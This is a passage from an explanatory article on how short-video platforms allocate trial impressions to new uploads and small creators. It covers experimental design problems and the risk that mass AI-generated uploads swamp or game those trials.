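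Trial impressions fell by 20%, viewers were more satisfied with the trial videos, and the pool of videos that the main recommender could use grew by 10%. However, a video that starts with the wrong audience has a low satisfaction rate, and therefore a low cutoff. The filter would let the clock video keep reaching people who don't care about clocks until it happened to reach some who did.

The number of trial viewers can also vary by video. In *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue that equal trials waste impressions because some videos would succeed without a trial, some would fail after any trial, and some would succeed with slightly more viewers than the equal share. Their model uses information about a video and early reactions to predict how many impressions it needs before the main recommender will pick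 it up. Videos with good prospects get just enough, borderline ones get the maximum, and those with poor prospects get an amount that depends on viewers' reactions. They report that impressions shifted from popular videos to the long tail, but don't say by how much.

Judging videos by their content could reduce the need for trials. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (Dzhoha, Mirylenka and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the fashion retailer Zalando, a model that uses video content could work better than one that learns from clicks, even with plenty of click data. On a short-video platform with about 100 million users, adding candidate videos chosen by a vision-language model raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%, according to *NEXT* (2026).

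### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit

In a standard test, some users get the new system and others keep the old one, but both groups usually choose from the same catalogue. Suppose 5% of users take part in the trial of 100 new items. All 625 clicks lost during the trial come from this group. Once the platform has found the five good items, it shows them to everyone, so the test group gets only 5% of the 4,000 extra clicks, or 200. A control group of the same size also gains 200 clicks, without losing any. The test therefore shows a loss of 625 clicks, even though the platform gained 3,375 overall.

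Su and colleagues avoided this by splitting the catalogue as well as the users. One group of 5% of users saw only one 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users saw only a different 5%. For one group, the recommender reserved some places for new and little-seen videos. The researchers then counted how many videos succeeded after their extra exposure ended.

With exploration, 119% more videos passed 100 positive interactions over seven days, and 59% more passed 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the 10,000, 1 million and 10 million marks. The gap widened over time because creators in the market with exploration also made more videos that succeeded.

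This is strong evidence that exploration finds future hits as well as niche work. It is weaker evidence about concentration. Viewers in each market had limited time, so some videos must have lost attention to the new successes, and Su and colleagues don't report which.

They also tested whether a larger catalogue makes users happier by hiding a different random selection of videos from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the share of videos hidden, and the loss grew over time. They infer that adding discoverable videos would help, but hiding videos at random also removes old favourites, which a new upload may not replace. They also expect the benefit to level off at some catalogue size.

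### Giving small creators more viewers

In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed two experiments that an Asian short-video platform ran in 2022. Both concerned creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, who made up about 99% of its creators.

In the viewer experiment, the platform hid a random half of small creators' videos from 4.5 million people for 11 days in December, while 9.1 million others got the usual recommendations. Hiding the videos raised average watch time by 0.33%. Small creators' videos seem to have been less engaging, as viewers finished 16% of them, compared with 36% of other creators' videos.

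The most active viewers made up only 1.8% of the total but accounted for 42% of watch time. Their watch time fell by about 0.1%, based on the published coefficients, and they watched videos from slightly fewer categories. The margin of error for the fall in watch time includes no change, but there is stronger evidence that these viewers responded less favourably than everyone else.

Hu and colleagues think active viewers value the variety that small creators provide. Their evidence is that the topics of a small creator's videos have an average HHI of 0.10, compared with 0.15 for other creators. The lower figure means that individual small creators tend to cover more topics, not that small creators as a group cover subjects that others ignore. A million creators who each divided their videos equally among the same ten subjects would also score 0.10.

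In the creator experiment, the platform raised the ranking weight of 480,048 small creators for two weeks in March and compared them with 480,353 others. The boosted creators got 266% more exposure and 290% more new followers than the control group, so the extra views led to new followers at about the same rate as ordinary views. They also uploaded 5.87% more videos, and rates of likes and comments did not change significantly.

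Exposure nearly quadrupled, but creators made only 6% more videos. Popular small creators, about 1% of the sample, gained roughly 460 extra followers each on the platform's scaled measure, while the rest gained about 6. By these figures, that 1% received between 40% and 50% of the extra followers. The popular creators also added more videos each, though their output rose by a smaller percentage. Boosting everyone equally therefore seems to have helped mainly those who were already doing best.

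Hu and colleagues suggest showing small creators' videos mainly to active viewers, which would make sense if those viewers mind these trial showings less. They have not tested this.

### When creators compete for the same viewers

The shared-catalogue problem also affects the creator experiment, because boosted creators can take views from the others. Suppose 100 boosted creators and 100 others each start with 10 views, and the boost moves two views per creator from the others to the boosted group. The boosted creators then have 12 views each and the others have 8, so the measured gain is 50%. If the platform boosted all 200, each would still have 10.

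Hu and colleagues didn't correct for this because their experiment involved less than 1% of the platform's traffic. That is reasonable for estimating the effect of boosting a few creators, since most of the extra views came from outside the experiment. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the platform boosted every small creator. If small creators had 10% of all views, giving each of them 266% more would raise their share to 37%.

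The bias can even reverse a result. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024), Zhan, Han and colleagues studied a new algorithm for paid promotion on Weixin Channels, the video service inside China's largest messaging app. They divided viewers and creators into three separate markets for eight days. The first used the new algorithm, the second used the old one, and the third assigned half its creators to each, as a normal creator test would.

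In the mixed market, videos under the new algorithm got 56% of the exposure instead of 50%, and they reached a different kind of viewer. On one of three engagement measures, the standard comparison showed a significant improvement, but the new algorithm was significantly worse in the separate markets. On another, the standard comparison showed a gain where there was none.

Separate markets give viewers fewer creators to choose from and let the platform run fewer tests at once. Zhan and colleagues therefore built a model of how videos compete for a place. Using the mixed market alone, it produced results close to those from the separate markets. The model covers only short-run effects. It takes the supply of videos as given, so it can't measure whether creators respond to a change by making different videos.

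### Guaranteeing a minimum

A platform could also promise every creator or upload a certain number of impressions. The recommender would have to meet this guarantee and would fill the remaining places as usual. The argument for a guarantee is that attention and income are very unevenly distributed. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, find that creators on the membership site Patreon whose only social network is YouTube earn a mean of $250 a month but a median of $47. They can't separate the effect of recommendation algorithms from that of differences in audiences.

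Google's system for allocating trials sets a minimum and a maximum number of impressions for each new video. This guarantees the video a trial but does not guarantee its creator a living, and published tests of lasting guarantees for creators seem to be scarce.

Guaranteeing new work a minimum number of impressions would be easy to abuse. Creators could cut one video into ten if the guarantee applied to each upload, or open ten accounts if it applied to each account. Spreading a fixed number of impressions very thinly may also fail to motivate creators, as in Chen and colleagues' model, where they need a substantial audience before good work is worth their effort.

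### Swamping and gaming the trials

Trials depend on viewers' attention, which doesn't grow with the number of uploads. Suppose mass production raises the number of new items in the earlier example from 100 to 1,000, still with only five good ones. If the platform still has 10,000 impressions for trials, each item gets 10. Promoting every item with at least two clicks would then select about three good items and about 86 others. With 100 items and 100 impressions each, nearly everything the platform promoted was good.

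Zou and Xu use a toy model of three trial pools, in which 5% of uploads are good at the start. If uploads triple while the number of good ones stays the same, almost everything in the top pool is still good. With ten times as many uploads, about 12% of the top pool is good, and with a hundred times as many, about 0.1% is. The platform could instead keep the number of trial viewers per video constant, but if people already spent 10% of their time on untested videos, a tenfold rise in uploads would increase that to 100%.

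Producers can also design videos to pass trials. Trials measure the cover and the first few seconds better than the rest, so a video with a strong opening and weak content after it does well. If all the added uploads just meet the bar, the share of good videos in the model falls to about 7% when uploads have only tripled. Paying creators per upload makes this worse, because the payment is nearly all profit when a video costs almost nothing to make.

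The hundredfold figure describes the capacity of Zou's own team, not the output of any platform. The team used to need five days for a five-minute animated video and could now make 20 a day without quality checks. On the Chinese video channel that Shi and colleagues studied, AI videos were about 30% of uploads up to May 2025. Even if none of them replaced a filmed video, they would have raised uploads to only about 1.4 times the number without them. However, these uploads came before the wave of code-generated videos that Zou and Xu describe, which began in September 2026.

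The model also assumes that viewers are the platform's only source of information. Real platforms can screen videos by their content or by the creator's record before showing them to anyone. Screening by record would favour established creators over the newcomers the trials are supposed to help.

Other remedies limit supply or bring in human judges. Zou and Xu mention that Amazon limits each self-publishing account to three new books a day. They favour having machines check routine content for basic quality and trusted experts pick out ambitious work for algorithms to promote. The blogging site Medium already does something similar, and WeChat was testing a version in October 2026, with Zou among its invited judges. An expert's opinion is worth far more than one viewer's swipe, but if a few experts choose for everyone, their favourites could become the new hits.
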